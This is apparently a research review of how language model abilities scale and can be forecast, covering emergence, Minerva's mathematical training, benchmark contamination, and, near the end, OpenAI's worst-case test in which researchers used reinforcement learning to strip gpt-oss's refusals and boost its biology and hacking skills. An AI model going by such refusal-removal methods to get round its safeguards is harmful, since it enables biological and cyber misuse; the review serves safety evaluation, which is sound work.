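In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training with five seeds. Between steps 230 and 250, the average length of the valid words it produced jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of invalid words peaked at about the same time and then collapsed. The training and validation losses showed no such break.

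The two researchers describe their measures as continuous, which would make their result a counterexample to the mirage argument, but it is a weak one. They count a word as valid only if every letter is right, the same all-or-nothing rule that produces leaps in p^L. By default the model also wrote the most probable character, so its output could change abruptly when one character's probability slightly exceeded another's. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo would expect a smooth loss alongside a sudden change in such counts.

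Ordinary training can produce sudden gains that the metric does not explain, as it did with the invented language and the addition models. We can't tell from those cases how common such gains are in large models. Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model is much closer to a commercial system, and its scores rose gradually after the turning point.

### Smooth loss, irregular scores

Benchmark scores can be hard to predict even when the loss falls smoothly and there are no sudden jumps, partly because probability shifts among the wrong options, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found. Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-way question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if each wrong option gets 0.2, but incorrectly if one of them gets the whole remaining 0.6, although the log-likelihood of the correct option is the same in both cases.

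They studied five families of open models on 12 benchmarks. The probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased, much as in the BIG-Bench results that Du and colleagues discuss. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out this variation, because a shift in probability from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them was close in probability to the right option. A forecaster would need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question, and they leave open whether such trends would extrapolate.

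According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. The other 61% are not all emergent abilities, since scores can also get worse as models grow, or get worse and then recover. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that choosing the metric carefully reduces this irregularity but cannot eliminate it, and cites Du and Zhao in support.

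Other researchers have found task scores more predictable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) accepts that scores are harder to predict than loss, but cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute. It adds that further training on the test task can make scores look more predictable. Krajewski's result holds under controlled conditions, which may explain much of the disagreement. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a similar restriction on the link between loss and ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that loss corresponds to capability across different model sizes, architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Specialized training changes the data, so a forecaster can't assume the old relationship between loss and score still holds.

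In chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) examines models trained on molecules written as text. Their pretraining loss fell with more parameters, data or compute, but their performance varied widely across chemical tasks. The paper suggests regularly testing checkpoints on a small sample of the target task instead of relying on the loss.

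*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) objects to the usual method of fitting an S-curve that predicts each task's score from the average loss on a validation text. The paper instead trains a neural network to forecast scores from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. This might help with specialized models, whose losses improve mainly on the tokens of one domain.

### Which tasks jump, and what happens when the data changes

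The persistent jumps and turning points occur mostly in tasks where a model has to get one thing right before it can do well at all. To add 40-digit numbers after practising on shorter ones, it needs a procedure that works at any length. To score above zero on MMLU, it has to answer with a valid option. Performance tends to improve from the start on tasks that reward many separate pieces of knowledge, such as trivia.

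Researchers disagree about what models lack before their MMLU scores jump. Zhao and colleagues point to the multiple-choice format, citing earlier work in which scores jumped once models had learned it. Du and colleagues think question difficulty matters more. RACE, a reading test on which their models improved smoothly, also uses multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples, so the format alone can't explain the turning point they found on MMLU.

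The format explains much of what happened when Zhao and colleagues changed the training data. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 half-billion-parameter models scored near 0%. At 10% the models split into two clusters, and above 20% they all scored around or above the guessing level of 25%. Adding data from the test task thus had much the same effect as using a larger model, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a much smaller share of questions to reach similar scores. But a rise from 0% to 25% mostly reflects learning to give a valid answer. Only the models above 25% had recovered some of the knowledge that the reset had disrupted.

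In their other experiment on training data, small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Will the dog that can swim bark?" English moves the main auxiliary verb, but a cruder rule moves the first one and produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The question examples in the training data fitted both rules. Among the other training sentences, the researchers varied the share whose nested structure favours the correct rule. When this share reached 10%, average accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules rose sharply, and individual models split between about 0% and 80–100%. Even when the share was 100%, some runs learned the wrong rule. With a 90% share, the split appeared as the models grew. The scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. This split persisted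 under a continuous loss, but the researchers report testing only the 90% mixture that way.

Of all the experiments in these studies, these two come closest to specialized training. Lubana and colleagues changed how many properties their language contained, but not how much of the training data came from one domain. None of the studies varied the amount of mathematics, code or biology in a large model's training while tracking its progress with a continuous metric.

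## Does counting compute by domain restore the trend?

A better metric removes only part of Minerva's jump. The other way to smooth it is to change the horizontal axis, so that a model with a lot of extra mathematical training is plotted further right than its total compute would put it. Minerva is a good test case because Google built it in three sizes, each from a PaLM model of the same size.

### What total compute predicts

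Analysts can estimate a model's total compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Analysts who know how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it trained on can instead multiply those two numbers, and then multiply by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. For the largest PaLM model, which trained on 780 billion tokens, this gives 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

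Lewkowycz and colleagues made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, with 5% general text mixed in. They tested Minerva on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and on GSM8K, which has easier word problems.

| Parameters | Added tokens | Added compute as a share of pretraining | MATH, PaLM → Minerva | GSM8K, PaLM → Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
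| 8 billion | 164 billion | 21% | 1.5% → 14.1% | 4.1% → 16.2% |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 14% | 4.4% → 27.6% | 33.0% → 52.4% |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 3% | 8.8% → 33.6% | 56.5% → 58.8% |

The largest Minerva model nearly quadrupled its MATH score with 3% more compute. Among the PaLM models, going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters took more than eight times the compute but only doubled the score. By that trend, 3% more compute should have added about 0.1 percentage points, but Minerva gained 24.8.

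Some conventions leave out the extra training. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, because known scaling laws are based on it, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. If Minerva's extra training is treated as fine-tuning, Minerva counts as having the same compute as PaLM, and the whole gain is off-trend.

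Forecasters also greatly underestimated progress on MATH. In 2021, when the best published score was about 7%, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score at the end of June 2022. They expected 12.7%. Just before that date, Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3% by sampling many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) attributes Minerva's gains largely to this voting and to prompts that elicit step-by-step reasoning. But voting accounts for only 16.7 of the 37.6 points by which the forecast missed, since Minerva scored 33.6% with one answer per problem. Google's general model, PaLM, scored 8.8%, which was below the forecast, so the forecasters had underestimated how much specialized training could improve the model, rather than the model itself.

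### Counting only the mathematics

A general model's domain compute is its total compute multiplied by the share of domain text in its training data, plus the compute from any later training on the domain. For Minerva, the later compute is easy to calculate, but the share of mathematics in PaLM's training data is unknown because Google described that data by source (web pages, books, social media and so on), not by subject.

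The table below shows predictions for each Minerva model under three guesses. For each guess, the predictions come from an S-curve fitted to the three PaLM scores against the logarithm of mathematics compute. The calculation is rough, and three scores are very few for fitting a curve.

| Assumed share of mathematics in PaLM's data | Predicted MATH score, 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
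| 0.01% | 33% | 49% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 15% | 26% | 33% |
| 1% | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| Minerva's actual score | 14% | 28% | 34% |

If 0.1% of PaLM's data was mathematics, the PaLM trend predicts all three Minerva scores to within two points, so the leap disappears. If the share was 1%, the largest Minerva still scores 17 points above the trend. A low share is plausible, because the usual cleaning of web pages strips out equations, which Minerva's data kept. But choosing 0.1% because it fits would be circular, since it uses the leap to set the compute axis that is meant to explain it.

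A fairer check is to apply the same 0.1% share to another benchmark, GSM8K. PaLM's trend there predicts 81% for the smallest Minerva, which scored 16.2%, and 97% for the largest, which scored 58.8%. So mathematics compute can't be the right axis for both benchmarks. Perhaps training on papers full of equations helps a model more with competition problems than with word problems, in which case the relevant domain is narrower than "mathematics". A forecaster would have to define that domain before seeing the scores.

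Equal amounts of domain compute can also differ in value. The smallest Minerva model trained on its mathematical text about four times over, while the largest didn't finish it once. Comparing domains is even harder. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) cites earlier work in which code needed more data per parameter than ordinary text, so a tenfold increase in compute may not bring the same progress in both.

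### What general training contributes

Domain compute treats all other training as worthless for the domain. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how wrong that is for Python code. They trained some models on Python from scratch and others on general text first, then on Python. For each model of the second kind, they worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it follows

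D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the amount of Python in the fine-tuning data, in characters, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 1.9 × 10^4, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with a billion parameters and a small dataset of a million characters of Python, the formula implies that general pretraining is worth another 600 million characters of Python. Making the dataset ten times as large raises that figure to only about 910 million, while making the model ten times as large instead raises it to more than 1.4 billion. When domain data is scarce, most of a specialized model's domain ability therefore comes from its general training, and a tenfold larger model increases that contribution about as much as a hundredfold larger dataset. For safety testers, this means that a fixed set of virology papers, for example, could become more useful with each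 generation of general models.

General text contains some Python, so hidden domain data might explain part of the transfer. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their text. To test this explanation, the researchers added that much Python to the pretraining data. If hidden Python explained the whole effect, the effective amount should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from ordinary text. The result is also a problem for simply counting compute by domain, because a small amount of code mixed into general text improved Python prediction more than its size would suggest.

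The formula holds only while domain data is scarce, which the paper defines as at most 10% of the data a model of a given size needs to get close to its best possible loss. With more data than that, general pretraining made the smallest models worse at Python than models trained from scratch, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. They tested only Python and don't know whether the formula would hold for other domains or for reinforcement learning.

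Nobody has published these constants for mathematics. If the Python constants held for mathematics, PaLM's general training would be worth about half a billion characters of mathematics, and Minerva's total would be about 150 billion, almost 300 times as much. A large gain would be expected on that axis. But the calculation extends the formula to a model hundreds of times larger than those Hernandez and colleagues trained, and to more domain data than they had.

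A later formula includes the amount of general training explicitly. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) takes it from work by Mikami and colleagues:

L(p, f) = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here L is the loss on the domain, p is the amount of pretraining data, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of data can remove. A, α and β are positive constants. G is the transfer gap, which stays the same however much general data the model sees. Suppose more pretraining halves the term A × p^(−α) from 1 to 0.5. If G is 0.1, the reducible part of the loss falls by 45%. If G is 4, it falls by only 10%, and a developer would need domain data to make much progress.

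Developers can estimate such constants with little compute before a large specialized run. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1% and then 10% of the dataset to see how much the remaining data is likely to add. This would forecast the loss, but developers would still have to predict dangerous abilities from it.

### Compression as the horizontal axis

Researchers can measure how well a model predicts new text from the domain instead of counting what went into the model. Pachocki points out that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and a token that it gave a probability of 1/8 takes three. Bits per character is the total number of bits divided by the number of characters, so a lower value means better prediction.

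*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) writes this measure as the loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens per character. This solves the tokenizer problem that Davidmanheim raised. A model that needs 2 bits per token, with four characters in each token, uses 0.5 bits per character. A model that needs 1.65 bits per token, with three characters in each, uses 0.55 bits per character, so it compresses worse despite its lower loss per token.

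*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted benchmark scores against bits per character for about 30 public models. The models differed in size, tokenizer and pretraining data, but their average scores fell close to a straight line. The pattern also held within coding and mathematical reasoning when the researchers measured compression on text from the same area. This is consistent with the domain explanation, under which extra training on code should lower a model's bits per character on code and move it along the line rather than above it.

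For three individual benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, the correlations between scores and bits per character were −0.88, −0.95 and −0.89. Even with a correlation of −0.95, the typical scatter around the line is about 31% of the standard deviation of the scores. If that standard deviation is 15 points, the scatter is about 5 points, so a model 5 points above the line is unremarkable. A gain of 25 points from specialized training with no improvement in compression would stand out clearly, but smaller departures would not.

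The 2025 paper repeated the comparison for open models built for code, after giving them the same brief training in the required answer formats. It found a logarithmic curve instead of a straight line, and suggests that the earlier line was only one end of that curve. Specialized models therefore follow a common relationship, but forecasts depend on its shape. On a logarithmic curve, each halving of bits per character adds the same number of points. If going from 0.8 to 0.4 adds 20 points, going from 0.4 to 0.2 adds another 20. A straight line through the first two results would give only 10 more, so the model at 0.2 would look 10 points off-trend because the forecaster assumed the wrong shape.

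Outsiders can't place Minerva on this axis, because neither its weights nor PaLM's are public. Compression is also a better guide to models before reinforcement learning than after it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan regards loss as a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o, at nearly the same loss, to reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured those losses on its own code, so choosing text from a technical domain did not fix the mismatch between loss and capability.

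### Effective compute can explain anything

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have raised performance by the same amount. Multiplying a model's actual training compute by this gain gives its effective compute. The paper applies the measure to published results on improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use tools, prompting it better, or choosing the best of several answers. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

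We can estimate such a gain from Minerva's smallest model. It scored 14.1% on MATH, more than the largest PaLM model, which used about 60 times as much compute as the smallest PaLM. The extra mathematical training therefore raised the MATH score by more than a sixtyfold increase in compute did. On GSM8K, however, the same Minerva model scored 16.2%, between the scores of the two smaller PaLM models, which corresponds to only a three- to fourfold increase in compute.

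The sixtyfold figure was calculated to put the model back on the MATH trend, so it has to be tested on a different benchmark. The largest PaLM model, which actually had about 60 times the compute, scored 56.5% on GSM8K. If the figure held there, this model would also score about 56%, but it scored 16.2%, so no single value of effective compute fits it on both benchmarks.

More recent work reduces the circularity by using many benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, builds an ability index without assuming how ability grows with time or compute. It compares ability with compute only after that, to estimate how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. A model can therefore score above the compute trend, and the paper finds that the method can detect sudden accelerations. A single ability number would still hide the unevenness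 of gains like Minerva's, which were large on one mathematics benchmark and small on another.

Measuring an improvement's effect in small models, then applying that factor to a large one, would avoid the circularity, but the factor may change with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new architecture is worth 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times in a run of 10^25. Patel and Han's estimate of the value of newer data comes from runs about a hundred thousand times smaller than the training of a large commercial model, so it may not apply at that scale.

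### When even the total is uncertain

All of these methods except compression require knowing how much compute a model used. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high.

Overestimating a model's compute can hide a real gain. Suppose scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and outsiders believe a model used five times as much as it did. They will expect about 7 points too many, so a model that is really 7 points above the trend will appear to be exactly on it. If analysts overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, the whole trend line would shift and each model would stay the same distance from it. The errors distort the comparison when they vary from one developer or year to another,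 which is likely if some companies publish their figures and others don't.

Kaplan's statement gives only an upper limit, and only for most of the models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the limit includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov adds that the company's largest models may still exceed it. The statement does not divide the total between pretraining and reinforcement learning, or between code, biology and everything else. That is a problem for rules that apply above a certain amount of total compute, and a bigger one for outsiders who want to plot compute by domain. Anthropic and its competitors have the training records to make that plot, but they would need to decide what counts as a domain before they see the scores.

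## What happens when the training data is changed on purpose?

Outsiders can't easily plot commercial models' scores against domain compute, but researchers can change the training data in their own experiments. Some have given many models the same extra training and compared their scores before and after. Others have trained pairs of models from scratch in the same way, except that they removed most of the text on a sensitive subject from one model's training data.

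### Practice for the test

Training a model on a benchmark's own questions makes its score on that benchmark meaningless. Training on the test task is milder, because the training data only resembles the kind of question in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* and regard the practice as acceptable or at least unavoidable. Some developers add questions with answers to the pretraining data. Stability AI rewrote part of the data for its StableLM 2 models to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures did best on benchmarks.

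Developers began to mention such choices in their technical reports in late 2023. The three researchers therefore divided 56 base models (models that have finished pretraining but have not learned to follow instructions) into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers then fitted one equation to all the scores on a benchmark:

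A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c, then rises at a rate of α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

That lead was about 7 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and 19 points on the word problems of GSM8K. If an older model scored 30% on GSM8K, a newer one with the same compute would be expected to score 49%. As a group, the newer models were off the trend set by the older ones.

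The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same data, going through it three times. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 worked mathematics problems. Afterwards the newer models' lead was close to zero and no longer statistically significant on either benchmark. The older models had gained far more from the training, and many that had scored near chance improved by ten points or more.

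Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether training on task data could have produced the newer models' lead. They trained copies of the older models on this data and compared them with the unmodified originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had, and the lead disappeared when both groups were trained further on task data. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and GSM8K accuracy. It was right 73.9% of the time, but only 52.5% after the older models were trained on task data, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

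When they divided the models by language instead of date, models trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. This lead also vanished after practice. An analyst who saw only the scores from before practice might have concluded that Chinese text makes models better at mathematics.

The GSM8K result is less precise than it first appears. In a second analysis with a more flexible curve, the newer models' remaining lead was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, so they could still have a real lead of up to about 6 points. Practice explains most of the 19-point gap, but perhaps not all of it.

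The correction also changes how the models rank. On GSM8K, they moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. Before practice, the Pythia models scored no better than guessing on MMLU and the Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Llama 2, but after practice all three families followed much the same trend. The best accuracy for a given amount of compute had still improved since November 2023, but by only about a sixth of the improvement in raw scores.

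### Knowing the answer or picking the letter

In a standard MMLU question, the model is given four lettered options and picks one. In a cloze test, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options together, and counts the most probable answer as its choice. A model can therefore do well on a cloze test without any skill in handling lettered options.

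When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned MMLU into a cloze test, the newer models' lead disappeared without any extra training. These models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there was no sign of greater knowledge.

ARC, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use the cloze method, and newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. This lead vanished after the researchers trained all the models on the same multiple-choice material they had used for MMLU. Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the lead, because the content of the questions was the same in both formats.

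This check does not apply to GSM8K, which has no lettered options, so the MMLU result can't show that the 19-point lead on GSM8K came only from format. A model that has practised on 600,000 mathematics problems and then solves more new ones has, in an ordinary sense, got better at such problems.

The researchers also tracked how the shape of the MMLU trend changed as the older models were given practice. At first, models rose above guessing at about 10^22 operations, roughly the compute of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10^20, roughly the compute of the 410-million-parameter Pythia and lower than before by a factor of about 17. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute also fit better, with R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for, rising from 0.63 to 0.95.

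These results all used accuracy, a threshold metric. Changing to a continuous metric had less effect than practice did. The Brier score on MMLU still improved sharply between 10^22 and 10^23 operations, contrary to what one would expect from the mirage argument. This agrees with the turning point Du and colleagues found under the same metric. The effect of practice supports Zhao and colleagues' view that the multiple-choice format is partly responsible.

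Practice moved the onset, but we can't conclude from this experiment that practice removed it. Only two of the older models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, were trained with fewer than 6 × 10^20 operations, the new onset. With so few models below that point, a straight line will fit well whether or not performance there is flat.

### Gaps that practice did not close

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks without adapting the practice material to the new tests. Newer models led on all five.

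| Benchmark | What it tests | Newer models' lead after practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | At most 0.2 points, not significant |
| MuSR | Reasoning | At most 0.2 points, not significant |
| BBH | Reasoning | Down 40% to 1.5 points, not significant |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge, with ten options per question | Down 19% to 2.4 points, still significant |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | Down 33%, still significant |

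The remaining leads may mean that the practice didn't match the tests closely enough. Most of the practice questions had four options, so models had little experience answering with letters beyond D. When the researchers cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. For MATH Level 5, they suggest the problems contain much more formatted algebra than the practice material. They did not test that idea, so newer models may really be better at hard mathematics.

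The correction depends on fine-tuning every model until more training on the task would not help. Otherwise, models that had already trained on the task during pretraining would keep an advantage. Fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The researchers acknowledge that suitable data may be expensive or may not exist for many tasks, and that outsiders would struggle to correct for a company's private task data. All three problems are likely to be worse for dangerous abilities, because few people can write good training material for them and not all of those people should share it.

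*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes training each model on a single example from the benchmark and then applying reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. Model rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, differed widely at first and became much more alike after this training. If two tests of similar skills rank models in the same order, the ranking probably depends less on familiarity with either format. However, the models practise on the questions that later determine their scores, so the method is better suited to comparing models than to measuring what a model could do before this training.

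### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning smaller models

If specialized training lets small models show an ability earlier, it might also help predict when larger models will have that ability without such training. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to make this prediction using only models that still scored at or near chance.

Like Du and colleagues, they used pretraining loss to measure how advanced a model is. They describe performance on a task as flat until the loss falls to some value E, after which it rises in a straight line. Fine-tuning raises E, so weaker models start to succeed, and more fine-tuning data raises it further. They found that E follows

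E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants estimated from the data. A forecaster fine-tunes several checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of task data, fits the curve, and extends it back to the handful of examples that a normal test prompt contains. The value of E at that point is the loss at which untuned models should begin to succeed.

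The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They tested four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). When they fitted the curve to all the 3-billion-parameter data, the forecasts missed the true loss by 0.003 to 0.064, and they counted any error within 0.1 as a success.

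That limit is generous, because an error of 0.1 can amount to more than a doubling of compute. According to the figures that Snell and colleagues use for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the loss was only 0.075 lower for the version with 70 billion parameters than for the one with 34 billion. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about twice the compute.

To test how far ahead the method can predict, they withheld the most advanced checkpoints and compared the compute of the best remaining one with that of the first model to show the ability. The method worked up to 4.3 times the remaining checkpoint's compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming score across a thousandfold gap in compute, but from models that could already solve some of the problems.

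Outside those limits, the forecasts could fail completely. When the researchers withheld the last four checkpoints on MMLU, the error was 2.3, which was larger than the loss at which the ability appeared. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, leaving out the three smallest fine-tuning sets produced errors of about 1.0 and 1.5. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed even though another that used less advanced checkpoints succeeded. A forecaster who didn't know the answer would have had trouble telling good forecasts from bad ones.

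They also tried a harder task, the APPS programming benchmark, on which the largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of problems on its first attempt. The method predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

One of their experiments tests whether different training data moves the turning point, a question Du and colleagues left open. Version 2 of OpenLLaMA was trained on a different mixture of text from version 1, including a large collection of code. With loss measured on the same sample of web text, version 1 began to beat guessing on MMLU at a loss of about 2.23, and version 2 at about 2.32. Version 2 therefore began to beat guessing while it was worse at predicting general text, and the method correctly forecast this order.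 The two versions also used different tokenizers, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the onset. It might bring out an ability the model already has, or it might speed up a real change inside the model. They found that changing the number of examples in the prompt had almost no effect on the onset, while a very restricted form of fine-tuning, which changes each weight matrix in only one direction, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. Such a small change has little room to store new knowledge, so this result seems to favour the first explanation, but the evidence is indirect.

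The researchers forecast success on the benchmark that supplied the fine-tuning examples, so their forecasts do not show that a model could use the ability elsewhere. They note that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents that must combine many skills.

### Training an open model for dangerous tasks

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and continue its training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users can fine-tune such models for harmful purposes or undo the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs to know what the model could do after someone else has specialized it.

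Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how capable an attacker could make it with further training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used reinforcement learning to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

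The model's scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. The most dramatic rise was on written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the specialized model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Charting these two scores would overstate the gain in biological ability, because much of the change was in willingness to answer. To measure the gain in ability, testers need to compare the specialized model with a version of the released model that doesn't refuse but is otherwise unchanged. The researchers attribute most of the overall improvement in biology to the end of refusals and to web browsing.

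The model remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that skill. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, a closed model from the same year, on one internal biology test and lower on the others. Its average on four external tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, was similar to o3's.

Training on cybersecurity helped much less. The model practised on 264 hacking-contest challenges and then attempted professional-level challenges it had not seen. Its score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The study's closest test of the skill outside the contest format used simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Every model scored zero on these unless it received hints, and practice on contests did not help.

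Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, mishandled tools and giving up too early. The model already had extensive training as an agent, which left little for a short period of specialized training to fix. Repeated attempts helped only slowly. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once.

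In a small experiment on pretraining data, the study also compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that is about as good on general tests. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. With refusals removed, the two models had similar biology scores, and the researchers describe gpt-oss as "not off trend". They suggest that attackers may therefore not gain much in a short time by adding biology text.

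This is weak evidence about how much domain data matters. Suppose ten times as much biology text raises a biology score by 10 points, and the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text. Halving the text would then lower the score by only about 3 points, and some of the tests have margins of error of several points. The researchers also did not try restoring the filtered documents, which they list among the steps that might have made their model more capable.

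OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in either domain. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The conclusion applies to one model and one training effort. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools basic, and they think even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

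### Leaving a subject out

OpenAI added training to a finished model, but researchers can measure the effect of domain data more directly by training the same model with and without it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they replaced documents that contained suspicious combinations of technical terms with other text, so that all the models trained for equally long. The stricter of their two filters removed 8 to 9% of documents.

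O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three other models could answer about a third of the questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers therefore report these questions separately.

| WMDP-Bio questions | Unfiltered model | Strict filter | Milder filter |
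|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Answerable from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The rest | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

Guessing scores 25%, so on the more reliable questions, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In cloze form, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models scored close to guessing, so some of the filtered models' remaining advantage on multiple-choice questions was probably skill at the format. Filtering hardly changed scores on unrelated subjects.

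The filter might also have removed multiple-choice questions about biology, leaving the models less familiar with the format. To rule this out, the researchers applied the correction from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, training an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents screened to remove sensitive biology. On the more reliable questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap stayed at nearly 10 points. Similar practice had eliminated the newer models' lead on MMLU, so the correction can distinguish missing knowledge from an unfamiliar format.

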